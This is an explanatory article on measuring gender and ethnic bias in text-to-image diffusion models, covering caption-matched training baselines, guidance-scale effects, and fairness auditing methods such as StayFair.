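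To cover so many models, the researchers generated only 300 pictures with each, three for each of 100 objects. Another model captioned the pictures, and a program compared the objects in the captions with those in the prompts. The audit's definition of bias includes any object that the user didn't request, such as a tree in a picture of an apple. The audit didn't measure ethnicity, so its scores can't be used to judge how a model depicts Iranians or Mexicans. Dehdashtian and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 put turbans on Iranians far more often than Stable Diffusion 2 did, a change that an audit of objects such as apples wouldn't detect.

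### Margin of error for 100 and 1,000 images

Three pictures of an object can only give shares of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so they are useful only as part of a larger total. For a share p measured in n independent pictures, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If half of 100 pictures of a group show a turban, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 100) = 0.098, or 9.8 percentage points, so the model's underlying rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 60%. With 1,000 pictures, the margin is 3.1 points, and the range narrows to about 47% to 53%. If two models each produce 100 pictures and both have rates near 50%, the margin for the difference between them is wider, at about 14 points.

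The formula covers only chance differences between samples, not classifier errors. In the earlier example, the race classifier turned a true share of 5% into a measured 13.5%. The margin around that result is 6.7 points with 100 pictures and 2.1 points with 1,000. The larger sample narrows the range to about 11% to 16%, which still excludes the true share.

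## Whether models exaggerate their training data or reflect its captions

To test for bias amplification in the strict sense, researchers must choose which of LAION's billions of images to use as the baseline. In a study of gender and occupations, Seshadri and colleagues showed that the measured amplification depends heavily on this choice. Their results are the main evidence that Stable Diffusion exaggerates its training data less than it appears to.

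### Women in images of 62 occupations

The 62 occupations ranged from mostly male ones, such as engineer, to mostly female ones, such as receptionist. For each occupation, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 made 500 images from each of four prompts with no mention of gender: "a photo of the face of an engineer", "a portrait photo of an engineer", "a photo of an engineer smiling" and "a photo of an engineer at work". For the training data, the researchers searched the English part of LAION-5B for captions that contained the occupation and picked 500 at random. They kept images with a single face and used CLIP to classify each person as a man or a woman.

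Let G be the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. The amplification for one occupation and one prompt is then:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Each term measures the distance from an even split. A is positive if the generated images are further from an even split than the training images, and negative if they are closer.

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. Smith and colleagues cite these figures in their survey as an example of amplification. But women made up 40% of the engineers in training images whose captions mentioned gender, and only 10% in those whose captions didn't. The prompts resemble the captions without gender words, and compared with the training images for those captions, A = 40 − 40 = 0.

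The two kinds of caption differ because people mention gender more often when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the captions for images of female mechanics had a gender word, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Suppose 20 of every 100 mechanics in the images are women. About 6 of the women and 56 of the men would then have captions without gender words, so women would make up about 10% of that subset. A model that matched this 10% would seem to have halved the share of women in the full set of training images.

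### Choosing captions that resemble the prompt

Captions and prompts also differ in other ways. Many captions describe an activity or a place, and a word can have several meanings. Captions containing "president" sometimes refer to the heads of companies or of a basketball team, but when prompted with the word, Stable Diffusion generated images of national leaders, often American ones.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore looked for captions worded like their prompts. They used Sentence-BERT, a text encoder that is not part of Stable Diffusion, to select the 500 captions closest to each prompt. The average cosine similarity between captions and prompts rose from 0.385 to 0.704. The table shows the average amplification, in percentage points, for each choice of training images.

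| Captions of the training images | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that contain the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar to the prompt and without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The generated images are the same in every row. About two-thirds of the amplification in version 1.4 therefore disappears when only the baseline changes.

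The researchers then kept the same training images but used their original captions as prompts, generating ten images from each. The average amplification in version 1.4 fell to 0.68. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because 59.5% of the captions mentioned gender, and almost any competent model will draw a woman when the prompt asks for a female mechanic. The model followed the stated gender 98% of the time.

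The average of 2.05 for captions without gender words is more informative, because the model had to fill in the gender itself. Some of these captions may still have mentioned indirect clues, such as a beard or a type of clothing. Both averages are small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Attorneys and the remaining amplification

Amplification averaged 4.35 for the closest captions but varied widely between prompts. It was 1.11 for "a photo of the face of", 3.06 for "smiling", 4.05 for "at work" and 8.72 for "a portrait photo of". The results for "face" and "smiling" were compatible with no amplification, but those for "portrait" and "at work" were not.

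Seshadri and colleagues could not explain the remaining amplification, but they suspect subtler differences between captions and prompts. The text encoder may also contribute, but they could not separate its effect because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. Sampling settings are another possible cause, since Roos and colleagues found that changing these settings alone can raise or lower bias in a trained model.

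Stable Diffusion's gender bias for attorneys depends on the wording of the prompt, so one prompt can't measure it. "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women. The training images of attorneys were fairly balanced. The words "portrait" and "at work" probably accompany different kinds of photograph in the training data, in which case each prompt needs its own baseline.

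Seshadri and colleagues left out of their averages any occupation that leaned towards men in the training images and towards women in the generated ones, or the reverse. If 48% of the attorneys in the training images were women and a prompt produced 80%, the average would exclude this 32-point change. Balanced occupations are the most likely to switch in this way, so the averages mostly describe occupations that already had a clear skew. The excluded occupations may also change with the choice of captions, so the rows of the table may not cover exactly the same occupations.

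### How matching captions changes the question

A model can copy its training data faithfully for every kind of caption and still produce a more skewed set of images. Let p(c) be the percentage of women in training images with captions of type c. If w(c) is the share of training captions of that type and u(c) is the share of prompts of that type, a model that copies perfectly gives:

T = Σ w(c) p(c)

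G = Σ u(c) p(c)

The two results can differ because people write prompts and captions differently. For engineers, p is 40 for captions with gender words and 10 for captions without them. Since p is 25 overall, about half the captions were of each type. None of the test prompts had gender words, so T = 25 and G = 10 even though the model has exaggerated nothing. The study's title alludes to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data weakens or reverses within each subgroup.

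Images generated from the prompt "engineer" show a smaller share of women than LAION does when the baseline includes all the captions. But when the baseline is limited to matched captions, the model mostly reproduces the gender balance it learned from that kind of text. Both results can be true, so a report of "amplification" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which captions the baseline includes.

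Matching also has a risk, because a researcher could make any amplification disappear by narrowing the baseline until it resembled the generated images. Seshadri and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing captions only by their text, regardless of what the images showed.

### Captions that name an ethnic group

The caption argument could also apply to ethnicity, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. A website may caption a picture of a Holi celebration "Indian festival" and a picture of a programmer in Bangalore "software developer at work". Both pictures show Indian people, but the model learns to associate the word "Indian" only with the first.

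Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of Indian people, 200 at festivals and 800 in everyday scenes. The word "Indian" appears in the captions of 120 festival photographs (60%) and 40 everyday ones (5%). Festivals make up 20% of all the photographs but 75% of those with "Indian" in the caption. A model that showed a festival in 75% of its images for "an Indian person" would exactly match the proportion in the photographs captioned "Indian".

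Matching training captions to prompts could also make amplification look larger. In the occupation study, gender words often marked the less common gender, so removing captions with those words made the baseline more skewed and amplification look smaller. Clothing words may have the opposite effect. If captions mention saris and turbans but rarely jeans, the images whose captions omit clothing will show traditional dress less often. A plain prompt such as "an Indian woman" resembles those captions, so generated images full of saris would look more exaggerated when compared with that group. Only a count of the training images could show which effect is larger.

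The argument explains clothes and settings better than faces. Photographs from one festival would show many different people, so festival captions alone don't explain why SDXL's Middle Eastern faces look so alike.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about what the training images show. LAION-400M is an earlier, smaller collection than LAION-5B, also drawn from Common Crawl. The researchers used software to find nearly 200 million people in the images, label their perceived gender and race, and write a new description of each person. They looked for topics that were unusually common in the descriptions of each group. For South Asian women, these included Hinduism, Sikhism, folk music, traditional dance, and customs and tradition. For White women, they included surfing, flowers, weddings and pregnancy.

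This fits the festival example, but the race labels may exaggerate the pattern. Girrbach and colleagues trained their race classifier on images whose captions contained a country or ethnic term and in which three vision-language models agreed on the person's race. Those models may have recognised South Asian women more easily in saris than in office clothes. If so, the classifier would have missed many South Asian women in everyday scenes.

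*BiasIG* (2026), a test of eight image generators, offers a less direct argument. The models leaned towards discriminatory associations, which *BiasIG* attributes to stereotypes and human reporting bias in the training data. Underrepresentation alone wouldn't explain this, because a model trained on too few pictures of Black people, for example, should draw too few of them in every context. Reporting bias means that people describe and publish some things more often than they occur. This would make the festival pictures dominate, but generated images alone can't show whether a model copied such a pattern or strengthened it.

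### The missing test for ethnicity

No published study appears to have repeated the caption test for ethnicity. Girrbach and colleagues came closest. For more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor" and "client", they compared the share of women in LAION-400M images whose captions contained the word with the share in images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. The share in the training images predicted about 63% of the variation between words in version 1.4. They also considered race, but their results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White.

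Even for gender, the 63% doesn't measure amplification. Suppose a model doubled every distance from an even split, so that 40% women in the training data became 30% in its images, and 30% became 10%. The training data would predict the model's results perfectly, even though the model exaggerated every skew. The researchers also didn't separate captions that mentioned gender from those that didn't, so the caption objection applies to their training counts too.

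Their data on crime show why each word needs its own count. In images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, the share of Middle Eastern people was three times their share in the whole collection. The share of Black people was about 50% higher, and the share of White people was 22% lower. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) generated 50 images of a "terrorist" with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 82% of the people they could classify looked Middle Eastern.

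The 82% for "terrorist" can't count as amplification until someone examines the training images captioned with that word. If Middle Eastern people made up 5% of the collection, tripling their share would give only 15%, far below 82%. But the 63 words also include "fraud", "burglary" and "phishing", and captions with the word "terrorist" may be much more skewed than the others.

A test for ethnicity could begin with the turbans that appeared in 27.3% of Stable Diffusion 2's images of Iranians. That is far above the real-world rate, but the figure for the training images is unknown. Many pictures with "Iranian" in the caption may come from news reports about clerics who hold political office. Researchers could count turbans in three steps:

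1. They could count them in all LAION images whose captions contain "Iranian".
2. They could repeat the count for captions worded like "a photo of an Iranian person".
3. They could use the captions themselves as prompts and compare each new image with the original.

The model would be copying its captions if turbans appeared in about 27% of the images in the second step, and exaggerating them if turbans appeared in 5%.

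Finding the right images would be harder than it was for occupations. The search terms that Girrbach and colleagues used for Middle Eastern people included "Turkey", "Georgia" and "Jordan", which also refer to a bird, an American state and a basketball player. For each group, they took a million people from images that matched its search terms. The labels from all three vision-language models matched the search category for 33.5% of the people in the Black category but only 2.7% in the Latino category. Some of the mismatches come from irrelevant pictures, and some from the difficulty of judging ethnicity by sight. A test that kept only people whom the models labelled as Latino would also discard many Latino people who don't fit the stereotype.

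### Comparing SDXL with a sample of LAION faces

AlDahoul and colleagues compared SDXL's images with a sample from LAION and concluded that the training data can't fully explain the model's biases. SDXL's images had a higher share of men than the sample (65% against about 50%) but a lower share of White people (47% against 63%).

Their sample doesn't answer the caption objection for gender. Two of the five keywords they used to choose images, "woman" and "man", specify a gender, but the prompt "a photo of a person" doesn't. If captions use "woman" for pictures of women more often than "man" for pictures of men, the keywords will select too many women, making SDXL's surplus of men look larger than it is.

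A random sample of faces suggests that this may have happened. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) selected about a million image addresses without using keywords. Of these images, 464,161 were still available to download, and they contained 79,902 usable faces. The classifiers FairFace and DeepFace both classified more faces as men than women. Girrbach and colleagues labelled 42% of the people in LAION-400M as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed, so men made up about 55% of those with a clear label. The table applies the amplification formula to SDXL's figure of 65% men, using each of these baselines.

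| Baseline | Men | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| AlDahoul and colleagues, keyword sample | 50% | 15 points |
| Girrbach and colleagues, LAION-400M | about 55% | about 10 points |
| Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, FairFace, English captions | 57% | 8 points |
| Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, FairFace, multilingual captions | 61% | 4 points |
| Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, DeepFace | over 70% | below −5 points |

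Depending on the baseline, SDXL amplifies the surplus of men strongly, slightly or not at all. Sampling error can't explain the spread, since the margin of error for the random faces is only about half a percentage point. The choice of classifier matters much more, as DeepFace and FairFace results for the same faces differ by about ten points. A sound comparison would use one classifier for both the training images and the generated ones, as AlDahoul and colleagues did, but on a sample chosen without gender words. Even a random sample of faces isn't a matched baseline for "a photo of a person", because it includes pictures with every kind of caption.

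The result for race is more stable. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that 50% to 60% of the faces were White, still above SDXL's 47%. Comparing SDXL only with images whose captions resemble the prompt would probably widen this gap. The prompt doesn't mention race, and if English captions mention race more often for minorities, as in "Black woman", White people will make up an even larger share of the images whose captions don't mention it. This is again an inference, but it supports the conclusion that SDXL did not amplify the White majority for this prompt.

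The White share was smaller, but the mix was still uneven. The classifier labelled 33% of SDXL's people Black, 5% Indian and 3% Asian, and White and Black people together made up 80%. These figures also come from a single prompt. When AlDahoul and colleagues used prompts naming 25 professions, White people were the largest group in 21 of them.

LAION is also only a stand-in for SDXL's undisclosed training data, and results from Wu and colleagues show that LAION's overall composition reveals little about what a particular prompt will produce. For "illegal person", 89.6% of the people in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images looked Latino, 62.8% in version 2.1's looked Black, and 67.3% in SDXL's looked Asian. The majority group changed between versions 1.5 and 2.1 even though both were trained on LAION-5B, but the two versions used different parts of the dataset and different text encoders.

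### Models trained without captions

Researchers can rule out the effect of captions by training a model without them. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, and on clothing pictures from DeepFashion. The models received no text or labels and learned only to produce images like those they were trained on. The researchers also sampled without guidance.

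For each attribute, such as "male" or "moustache", they compared its share in 10,000 generated images with its share in real images that they had kept out of training:

shift = |P(generated) − P(real)|

The same classifier labelled both sets, so an error that affects them equally cancels out. The table shows the lowest average shifts during training.

| Attributes | CelebA | DeepFashion |
|---|---|---|
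| Clear-cut, such as "male" or "striped" | 0.71 points | 0.98 points |
| Graded, such as "young" or "loose" | 3.25 points | 4.73 points |

The larger shifts for graded attributes come partly from the classifier. Many faces lie near its boundary between young and not young, so a slight change in the images can alter hundreds of labels. A similar change alters few male labels because few faces lie near the boundary between male and not male. "No beard" was also a graded attribute, so studies that count beards in generated images should check where their classifier sets that boundary.

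A shift of less than one point for attributes such as gender is far smaller than the 12.57 points from the plain keyword match in the occupation study. Learning to remove noise therefore doesn't seem to exaggerate gender much by itself. A larger gap in Stable Diffusion is more likely to come from things these models lacked, such as captions, a text encoder and guidance. The architecture matters too, since a smaller diffusion model and BigGAN, a different type of model, had larger shifts.

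These results provide only weak reassurance about ethnic groups. Neither collection has ethnicity labels, and celebrity portraits are much more uniform than pictures from the open web. The formula also hides losses among rare features. If a feature appears in 2% of the real images and 1% of the generated ones, the shift is only one percentage point, so a model could lose half of a small minority and still score well. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the change, it also doesn't show whether a shift is towards an even split or away from it.

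### What users type

One could reply that the caption argument makes no difference to users, since a person who types "an engineer" gets 10% women whether the model exaggerated its data or reflected captions that lack gender words. Seshadri and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to write prompts that match training captions, and they advise dataset builders to consider how people use the models.

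The reply is correct about what users see, provided that their prompts don't describe the person. Short prompts leave this out, but long ones can too. One prompt in the collections that Wu and colleagues used is for "low-poly art by Bouguereau rendered with redshift and octane render". It specifies a style, an artist and two pieces of software, but nothing about who should appear.

Extra detail may also help some groups less than others. In the study of everyday activities by Ghosh and colleagues, adding "cooking" or "hiking" changed SDXL's pictures of people from Western countries much more than its pictures of people from the Global South. The caption argument could explain this if captions that combine "Egypt" and "cooking" also come mainly from tourism and folklore. But the same result would appear if the model attached traditional dress to the word "Egypt" too strongly. Distinguishing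 between these explanations would require counting the relevant training images.

The cause matters for anyone who wants to change the images. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts. In the invented example of Indian photographs, adding "Indian" to the captions of all 1,000 pictures would cut the share of festival pictures among those captioned "Indian" from 75% to 20%, without adding any photographs. Recaptioning would help much less if the model exaggerated whatever was most common under the word.

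## How guidance and sampling settings exaggerate typical features

The models that Zhang and colleagues trained lacked guidance as well as captions. Nearly all large image generators use guidance to make pictures follow the prompt. Because guidance acts only while the model generates a picture, researchers can test its effect by changing its strength and keeping the training data, captions and text encoder the same.

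### Classifier-free guidance

In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol improved a diffusion model's pictures by adding a classifier, a second network that recognised what a noisy picture showed and steered each step towards pictures it could label more confidently. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the need for this second network. During training, they replaced the label with an empty one for a random share of the images, so a single network learned to remove noise both with and without a label. At every step of generation, the network makes both predictions and the program combines them:

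guided prediction = f(x, t, ∅) + w · [f(x, t, c) − f(x, t, ∅)]

As before, f is the network's prediction of the noise in picture x at noise level t. The symbol c stands for the prompt and ∅ for an empty prompt, so the bracket contains the difference the prompt makes. The guidance scale is w. At w = 0 the program ignores the prompt, and at w = 1 it uses the ordinary prediction for that prompt. Higher values move the result past the ordinary prediction, further from the one for the empty prompt. Some papers number the scale differently, and Ho and Salimans write w = 1 for what is w = 2 here.

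Ho and Salimans found that guidance improved individual pictures but reduced variety. Astolfi, Careil and colleagues found the same trade-off in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, where stronger guidance made pictures more realistic and closer to the prompt but less varied (*Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, 2024). Very strong guidance also gives pictures garish colours. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that pictures made with high guidance still score better on most automatic measures, which may be one reason developers keep it high.

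### A dress that spreads from 40% to 94% of pictures

If the network's two predictions were exact, guidance would steer the process towards pictures in proportion to:

p(x) · p(c|x)^w

Here p(x) is how common a picture is in the training data, whatever its caption, and p(c|x) is the probability that it has caption c. At w = 1, the formula gives the ordinary distribution of pictures with that caption. At w = 2, p(c|x) is squared, so pictures that are especially likely to have the caption become more common relative to the rest.

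Suppose a training set has 100,000 photographs, and 2,600 of them show a certain traditional dress. A group label appears in the captions of half of these photographs and 2% of the other 97,400. The table shows each count (2,600 and 97,400) multiplied by its probability of the label, once for w = 1 and twice for w = 2.

| Guidance scale | Weight of pictures with the dress | Weight of pictures without it | Share with the dress |
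|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 2,600 | 97,400 | 2.6% |
| w = 1 | 2,600 × 0.5 = 1,300 | 97,400 × 0.02 = 1,948 | 40% |
| w = 2 | 2,600 × 0.5² = 650 | 97,400 × 0.02² ≈ 39 | 94% |

The dress appears in only 40% of the labelled photographs, but it dominates the generated images at w = 2 because a picture with the dress is 25 times as likely to have the label as a picture without it. Guidance therefore favours features that set a group apart, even if most members of the group lack them. A feature that is equally common with and without the label, such as a smile, would appear at the same rate at any guidance scale.

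The same rule can be written with odds, the ratio of pictures that have a feature to pictures that don't:

odds(w) = odds(0) × [odds(1) / odds(0)]^w

Guidance makes a feature more common if the prompt already makes it more common than it is without a prompt. It can therefore amplify caption effects. In the earlier invented example, festivals made up 75% of the photographs captioned "Indian", and guidance with w = 2 would raise that share to 97% in the generated images.

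### Where real samples depart from the formula

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the default guidance scale as 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for the 2025 model FLUX.2. At 7.5, the formula would leave about one picture in 800 million without the dress. Real generators also lose variety at such settings, but far less.

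One reason is that the program applies guidance to noisy pictures, not finished ones. At each step it combines the distributions of noisy pictures for the prompt and for no prompt. Adding noise to the formula's target distribution would give a different result, so the steps don't lead exactly to that target. A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step can also produce a different distribution from one that doesn't, even with the same guided network, and neither distribution matches the formula. The 94% shows the direction of the effect and how strong it could be, but it isn't a prediction of the share of dresses in any real model's pictures.

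### Exaggerated features and a central picture

In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly what guidance produces in a simplified case. Generators make poorer pictures without a prompt than with one, so the researchers represented the unprompted pictures as a single broad cloud of points centred at m. The pictures for a prompt form several clusters, with centres m₁, m₂ and so on, all equally far from m. For a prompt about a fox, one cluster might contain foxes facing left and another foxes facing right.

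Guidance then has two effects. The first moves each cluster away from the unprompted centre:

new centre = m + w(mₖ − m)

If two clusters lie at −3 and 3 on a line, with m at 0, they move to −9 and 9 at w = 3. Whatever distinguishes a cluster from unprompted pictures becomes stronger. The second effect multiplies the probability of each picture by a factor proportional to:

exp(−[(w − 1) / 2w] · |z|²)

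Here z is the starting noise that leads to the picture. The factor is largest when z is zero, so samples concentrate around the picture the model would make from no noise. The fraction in the formula is 0 at w = 1 and 0.25 at w = 2, and it stays below 0.5 however high w becomes. Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that the region favoured by this factor never becomes narrower than one of the original clusters. Some variety therefore survives even very strong guidance.

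The researchers tested both effects on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a small version of FLUX.2 and their own models. With stronger guidance, samples moved further in the direction from the unprompted average to their cluster, but did not move overall along random directions. This is weak support for the first effect because the result was largely built into the measurement. They had defined the cluster direction by where the clusters ended up at w = 12, and chosen the random directions at right angles to it.

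The test of the second effect is better. The researchers chose prompts with two likely outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. They used FLUX.2 to generate 512 pictures per prompt at each guidance scale, reusing the same starting noises. To approximate the central picture, they removed most of the coarse structure from the starting noise, because starting from pure zeros often produced severely flawed images. For prompts whose outcomes were split almost evenly at w = 1, the outcome shown in the central picture became more common as guidance increased, but the other outcome did not disappear. Their main chart shows the five prompts with the largest increases, so the typical effect is smaller.

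None of these tests involved ethnicity; the subjects included foxes, sailboats, teapots and fire engines. If the result carries over to people, an even split between men in suits and men in robes could shift towards whichever the central picture shows. This fits loosely with the FLUX.1 picture of an Iranian person that Dehdashtian and colleagues examined, whose first step pointed towards a man with a turban and beard.

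### Early and late losses of variety

Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, had earlier explained the loss of variety by dividing generation into three stages:

1. In the direction shift, the picture is almost pure noise. Guidance pulls it towards an exaggerated version of the average for the prompt, which lies closer to the larger clusters.
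2. In the mode separation, each picture settles into one of the clusters. Guidance speeds this up but doesn't change which starting positions lead to which cluster. Smaller clusters lose out because the first stage has left few pictures in a position to reach them.
3. In the concentration, guidance pulls the pictures within each cluster closer together, so that fine details become more alike.

In pictures of people, losing small clusters could remove the men in suits from a set of images, while concentration could give the remaining men similar faces. This is an inference from Jin and colleagues' work, which used scenes.

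For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong guidance in the early steps gave mostly bathrooms with large windows and cool colours. Weak early guidance gave more varied layouts and colours, even when the guidance became strong later. To study the last stage, the researchers made small random changes to a half-finished picture of a futuristic city and then completed each version. With weak guidance throughout, the finished versions differed by a mean squared error of 0.0103. When the guidance became strong late, the difference fell to 0.0025, and the flying cars were nearly identical. Each of these results comes from a single example. In larger tests at high guidance scales, guidance that was weak at the start and end and strong in the middle gave more variety than a constant setting, as the theory predicts.

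Pfrommer and colleagues agree that weaker outcomes survive, but their samples gather around the central picture, whereas in Jin and colleagues' account guidance favours the largest cluster. That account also seems to conflict with the invented example, in which a dress worn by a minority became the most common outcome. The difference arises because Jin and colleagues' proof assumes that the two clusters are equally far from the centre of the unprompted distribution. Neither cluster is then rarer than the other without a prompt, so guidance favours the larger one. The dress is rare without the label, and this advantage can outweigh its smaller share among labelled photographs. To predict whether guidance makes a robe more or less common, researchers would need to know how often it appears both without a prompt and with the group label.

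### Below and above the dataset's level

Guidance doesn't always increase a skew. Roos and colleagues trained small diffusion models on data with a known bias, so they could measure amplification in the strict sense. One dataset paired handwritten digits with background colours. Another was a set of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men.

In both cases, the bias rose with the guidance scale. It was below the level in the training data at low guidance, especially when the model used fewer steps, and above that level at high guidance. The same trained model could therefore appear to reduce or amplify bias depending on a setting that the user controls. An audit at only one guidance scale can't show whether a model reduces or amplifies bias at other scales.

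Increasing the number of sampling steps also reduced diversity. Roos and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and found that the share of women fell from 5.1% at 6 steps to 1.3% at 250. The smallest sample had 673 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They used a vision-language model to classify each person as male or not, and its errors could affect shares this small.

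The rise for lawyers shows only that the step count can change how biased a model looks. It isn't evidence of amplification in the strict sense, because the researchers didn't measure the share of men in the matching training images. They left this out because it would have required the caption matching that Seshadri and colleagues used.

Roos and colleagues suspect that using few steps causes early numerical errors that move pictures off the usual path, so that some end up with rarer features. If so, the lower bias at few steps is a side effect of inaccurate sampling, and results with many steps are closer to what the model has learned. A score for picture quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising, so some of the extra steps added bias without making better pictures.

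The researchers tested only colours and gender. Their results suggest that stronger guidance or more sampling steps could also make a trait such as a beard more common, but they did not test this for any ethnic group.

### StayFair and the effect of the empty prompt

Kim and colleagues separated the effect of guidance from the bias that a model already has. Let Q(w) be a group's share of the pictures at guidance scale w, and let T be a target, such as an equal split. They choose a reference scale r, which is normally 1, and write:

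Q(w) − T = [Q(w) − Q(r)] + [Q(r) − T]

The first bracket is the guidance bias, which changes with the scale. The second is the model bias, which doesn't.

In a small test, coloured digits stood in for people. Each digit represented an occupation, and red or green represented gender. The share of red in the training data ranged from 20% to 80%. At a guidance scale of w = 1, the generated shares differed from the training shares by about two percentage points, and the gap widened as w increased. About two-thirds of the change occurred between the two lowest scales tested, so an audit that starts at a fairly high scale can miss most of the effect.

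They then generated faces for 33 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, using five guidance scales per model. In FLUX.2, the gap between an occupation's highest and lowest share of women across the five scales averaged 15.9 percentage points.

Higher guidance strengthened male majorities more often than female ones. Kim and colleagues had data on the majority gender in the US workforce for 25 of the occupations, and they tested four wordings of each prompt. In FLUX.2, higher guidance strengthened the real-world majority for 96.2% of the prompts about mostly male occupations but only 39.6% of those about mostly female ones. The figures were much closer in Stable Diffusion 3, at 75.0% and 70.8%.

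They attribute this difference to the empty prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3, occupations with more than about 61% women at low guidance tended to gain women as guidance increased, while those below that point tended to lose them. In FLUX.2, the threshold was about 63%. The odds formula predicts this pattern if women make up about 61% of the people in unprompted pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in those from FLUX.2. For an occupation with 55% women at w = 1 and an unprompted share of 61%, the formula gives 49% at w = 2. Guidance pushes the pictures towards men because the prompt produces a smaller share of women than no prompt does, even though it produces more women than men.

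The turning point only estimates the unprompted share. In the test with coloured digits it was 45%, although red made up 50% of the data. To test their explanation, Kim and colleagues shifted the embedding of the empty prompt towards "male". The turning point moved to 52% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% in FLUX.2, and guidance treated male and female majorities more evenly. They suggest that developers may have made unprompted pictures more female while trying to rebalance gender, and so made pictures of some occupations more male. Neither developer has published enough about its training to check this.

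Their method, StayFair, uses such shifts to keep a group's share steady as the user changes the guidance scale:

E(new empty prompt) = E(empty prompt) + α · direction from "female" to "male"

E is the text embedding. For each prompt, a search finds the α that makes the share of women most similar at the lowest and highest scales. In FLUX.2, this reduced the average difference between scales from 15.9 to 8.4 points without a clear loss of image quality. At the worst scale, the share of women was still 36.0 points from an even split on average, compared with 44.3 before. Much of the imbalance therefore comes from the model itself, and changing the guidance can't remove it.

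Bias also varies with the guidance scale (w) in models that developers have already corrected for it. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 retrained for gender balance at w = 7.5 was less balanced at other scales, with an average difference of 19.3 points between scales. StayFair reduced this difference to 9.4 points. Retraining at randomly chosen scales reduced it only to 12.0 and left the pictures less balanced on average.

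### Auditing a model at many guidance scales

Testing every prompt at many scales takes a lot of computing, because each picture requires a full run of the generator. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose a shortcut and test it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without StayFair. It works as follows:

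1. The company that provides the model generates pictures for one prompt at several guidance scales, saves the unfinished picture at each of the 50 steps and gives these records to the auditor.
2. The auditor checks the records and uses CLIP to give each unfinished picture a score between 0 and 1 for how masculine the person looks.
3. A small network learns how this score changes from step to step at different guidance scales.
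4. The auditor uses the small network to simulate new runs, including runs at scales that the generator never used, without drawing any pictures.

If ρ(w) is the average final score at scale w, the audit looks for the largest gap from an even balance:

gap = max over w of |ρ(w) − 0.5|

The model passes if the gap is clearly below 0.10 and fails if it is clearly above. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive.

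| Prompt | Gap in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gap with StayFair | Result for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367–0.468 | 0.162–0.263 | Fail |
| Librarian | 0.405–0.506 | 0.338–0.439 | Fail |
| Scientist | 0.068–0.168 | 0.041–0.142 | Inconclusive |

StayFair reduced the gap considerably for lawyers but only slightly for librarians. This is consistent with its design, which is meant to keep the balance steady across guidance scales rather than produce an even split.

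A simulated run took 0.259 seconds and a real one 5.035, so the simulation was about 19 times as fast, not counting the time needed to prepare the small network. For each prompt, Rahman and colleagues generated 6,000 pictures, 1,000 at each of six scales, and another 1,600 for evaluation. A direct audit with 1,000 pictures at each of eight scales would need 8,000. The shortcut therefore saves little time in a single audit of a new prompt, but it could save a lot if the auditor wants many more samples or scales for the same prompt.

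The simulation also adds error. In 18 of 24 combinations of prompt and scale, its scores differed from the real ones by no more than would be expected from chance. The largest difference was 0.093, almost as large as the audit's limit of 0.10. The ranges in the table cover only sampling error, so they are too narrow. This matters little for librarians, whose gap is far above the limit, but it could change the result in a close case. CLIP is also a questionable way to score images from a generator that uses a CLIP text encoder.

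### From occupations to ethnic stereotypes

Kim and colleagues repeated their occupation test for race in Stable Diffusion 3, sorting faces into White, Black, Asian and Indian. Between the two guidance scales that differed most, the racial mix changed by an average of 20.2 percentage points. StayFair reduced this to 16.0 points. Guidance didn't always favour the majority. For "author", the largest group grew at the expense of a smaller one, while the reverse happened for "singer" and "scientist". For "photographer", two groups grew at once.

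These prompts named no group, so the experiment tests who appears as an author or a singer. It doesn't measure how the model draws someone whom the prompt calls Iranian or Mexican. The regional test by Astolfi and colleagues used prompts that combine 27 everyday objects with the names of six world regions. Newer versions of Stable Diffusion gave less varied pictures than older ones for every region. But that test compares models that differ in many ways, and it covers objects instead of people.

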